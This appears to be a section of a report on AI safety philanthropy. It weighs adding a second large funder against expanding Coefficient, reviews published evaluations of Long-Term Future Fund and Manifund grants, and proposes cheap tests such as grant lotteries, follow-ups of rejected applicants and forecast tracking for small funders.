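In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing manager doubts that evaluation time is the main bottleneck and thinks the field needs to get better at noticing important considerations it has underrated. Full-time grantmaking may not be a good way to develop that skill, so the fund relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. Manifund makes a similar case for its part-time regrantors. Both cases suggest that a new funder could find capable grantmakers outside Coefficient, at least for small grants.

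Whether a second funder would do more good than a larger Coefficient depends on how much of its money would go to projects Coefficient overlooks. As a hypothetical example, suppose Coefficient's first billion dollars achieves 1 unit of value per dollar, and a second billion would achieve 0.6 because the best projects it knows of already have money. Suppose also that a new funder has worse judgment and achieves 20% less than Coefficient would with the same kind of grant. It would achieve 0.8 per dollar on good projects that Coefficient overlooks, and 0.48 on projects Coefficient would have funded next. The new funder would then do better than a larger Coefficient if more than 37.5% of its money went to overlooked projects. If it hired people who already agree with Coefficient, it would lose this advantage because it would fund mostly the same projects.

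A second funder would also make a total collapse in funding less likely. If each funder has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.04%. The field's average loss is the same, but a group that gets half its budget from each could survive losing one. Two foundations that both depend on AI company shares would give much less protection.

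The unilateralist's curse remains a serious objection to adding funders, because each one gives a harmful project another chance to find support. Supporters of a second funder reply that donors could afford perhaps a dozen large foundations, not hundreds, and that a few funders who share information are safer than one that nobody checks. The second point holds only if the funders do share information about dangerous projects. SFC's panel is an early attempt at this, but it cannot stop a grant, and its members include other organizations in the field, which may compete with the applicants they assess.

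On balance, adding another large funder seems better than doubling Coefficient, as long as the new funder hires from different places and agrees to share warnings. The benefit would be small if Coefficient's staff ended up advising the new funder.

### What funders have published about their own grants

The most systematic published evaluation is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Sempere searched the web for the results of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the fund made them.

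| Outcome | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

The share of grants that met expectations is 48% if the six with unknown outcomes all failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Some grantees had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work, so Sempere warns against treating a lack of visible results as failure. The evaluation excluded five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. One person judged each grant against its own aims, so "success" could mean very different things for a video channel and a research project.

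People with experience of the work they had proposed seemed to do better. If funders therefore waited until applicants had shown what they could do, they would favor those who can afford to work unpaid. The pattern also doesn't show how much the grants helped, because experienced people might have done just as well without them.

In 2026, Manifund reviewed its regrants and highlighted six successes. Its main example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave Timaeus, a research group, in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget so far.

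This counts later funding as a sign of value, which is risky because, as the Dutch near-miss study showed, one grant helps people win the next. Four regrantors were also willing to back Timaeus, so it might have found money elsewhere. Manifund wrote the review to raise money, though it does acknowledge that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, already had $2 million from other funders when regrantors supported it.

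Researchers have enough public information for a fairer study. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, with their reasons. Manifund also publishes project proposals, so researchers could probably follow the projects that raised no money and compare them with similar funded ones.

Donors currently have little independent help in choosing between AI safety funds. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, that conclusion doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a different remit. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators of work on catastrophic risks in 2026, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for assessment.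 Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027.

### Cheap tests for a small funder

The most convincing test would be a lottery, but a single small one can detect only very large effects. Suppose a fund has 60 borderline applicants and money for 30. It draws lots, then checks a year later who has produced AI safety research that somebody else has used. If 40% of the losers have, the share among winners would have to be about 75% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few grants are likely to have an effect that large.

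If the grant really raised the share from 40% to 55%, the trial would miss the effect nearly four times out of five. Even if 17 winners and 12 losers succeeded, a difference of 17 percentage points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points worse to 42 points better.

Detecting an increase from 40% to 55% would take about 350 applicants, or roughly six such lotteries. A fund with eight borderline cases a month would need more than three and a half years to reach that number. Six funds could do it much sooner if they agreed to measure the same outcomes, held separate draws and combined the results. BlueDot might be able to do it alone, since it has made more than 1,200 mostly small grants in 2026. With 30 borderline applicants a month, it could finish in a year.

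Pooling would also give funders a reason to share records. Many applicants who lose will apply to another fund, and an evaluator who doesn't know which of them won money there will misread the result.

Funders that don't want a lottery can follow up with the applicants they narrowly reject, since they already know who these people are. An evaluator could spend an hour on each of 60 borderline applicants, half of them funded, looking for published work and sending three short questions. At $100 an hour, that would cost $6,000, about a sixth of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022 and early 2023. The evaluator shouldn't know who received money and should ask everyone the same questions. The results would still be weaker evidence than a lottery's, because the fund didn't choose whom to fund at random.

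The fund would also have to ask applicants for permission in the application form. In Bergal and colleagues' data, 52 of the 327 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. An evaluator could publish totals without identifying anyone, as Sempere did.

Recording decisions properly would cost even less. Before discussing an application, each grantmaker could write down a score, the main reason for it, and a forecast of what the applicant will achieve. The fund could then see whether grantmakers change their minds after seeing a colleague's view. This influence is a particular risk on platforms like grantmaking.ai that invite public comments and expert endorsements. The fund could also check the forecasts. If a grantmaker gave 50 applicants a 40% chance of success each, about 20 should succeed, and fewer than 13 or more than 27 would suggest that the forecasts were badly off.

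Some critics want AI safety funders to score applications against written criteria, as many traditional charities do. Written criteria would help applicants and make decisions easier to check. But if the total score decided who got funded, the funder would reintroduce averaging. It could avoid this by letting staff overrule the total if they explain why.

A funder can also look for natural comparisons in its old records. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund supported 34 of 211 applications (16%) in 2020 and 263 of 878 (30%) between March 2022 and March 2023. If the fund kept its scores, an evaluator could check whether the later grants that would have failed the stricter 2020 standard did worse than the rest. If they did about as well, the fund could reasonably have kept expanding, although the applicants and the field had also changed.

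Azoulay has proposed four experiments for NIH, and some would be easier to run in AI safety. In the first, the funder tells randomly chosen grantees, right after they win, that their grant will last longer than planned. In the second, it tells them that their renewal application must not include preliminary data, which should free them to start something new. In the third, it excuses them from progress reports and encourages them to follow their research wherever it leads. In the fourth, reviewers get a limited number of voting credits, and each additional vote on the same proposal uses more credits than the last, so that strong opinions count for more.

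Azoulay expected three of these to take a full grant cycle, which at NIH means several years. With six-month stipends, a fund could see the first effects within a year or so. The extension experiment is the most useful for AI safety because it directly tests whether junior researchers become bolder when their funding is more secure. It is also the most expensive. Giving 30 of 60 researchers an extra year at $60,000 each would cost $1.8 million, though the money would still pay for research. The fund would need to record each person's plans before announcing the extensions, then have someone who doesn't know who received one judge how far each person's later work departed from those plans.
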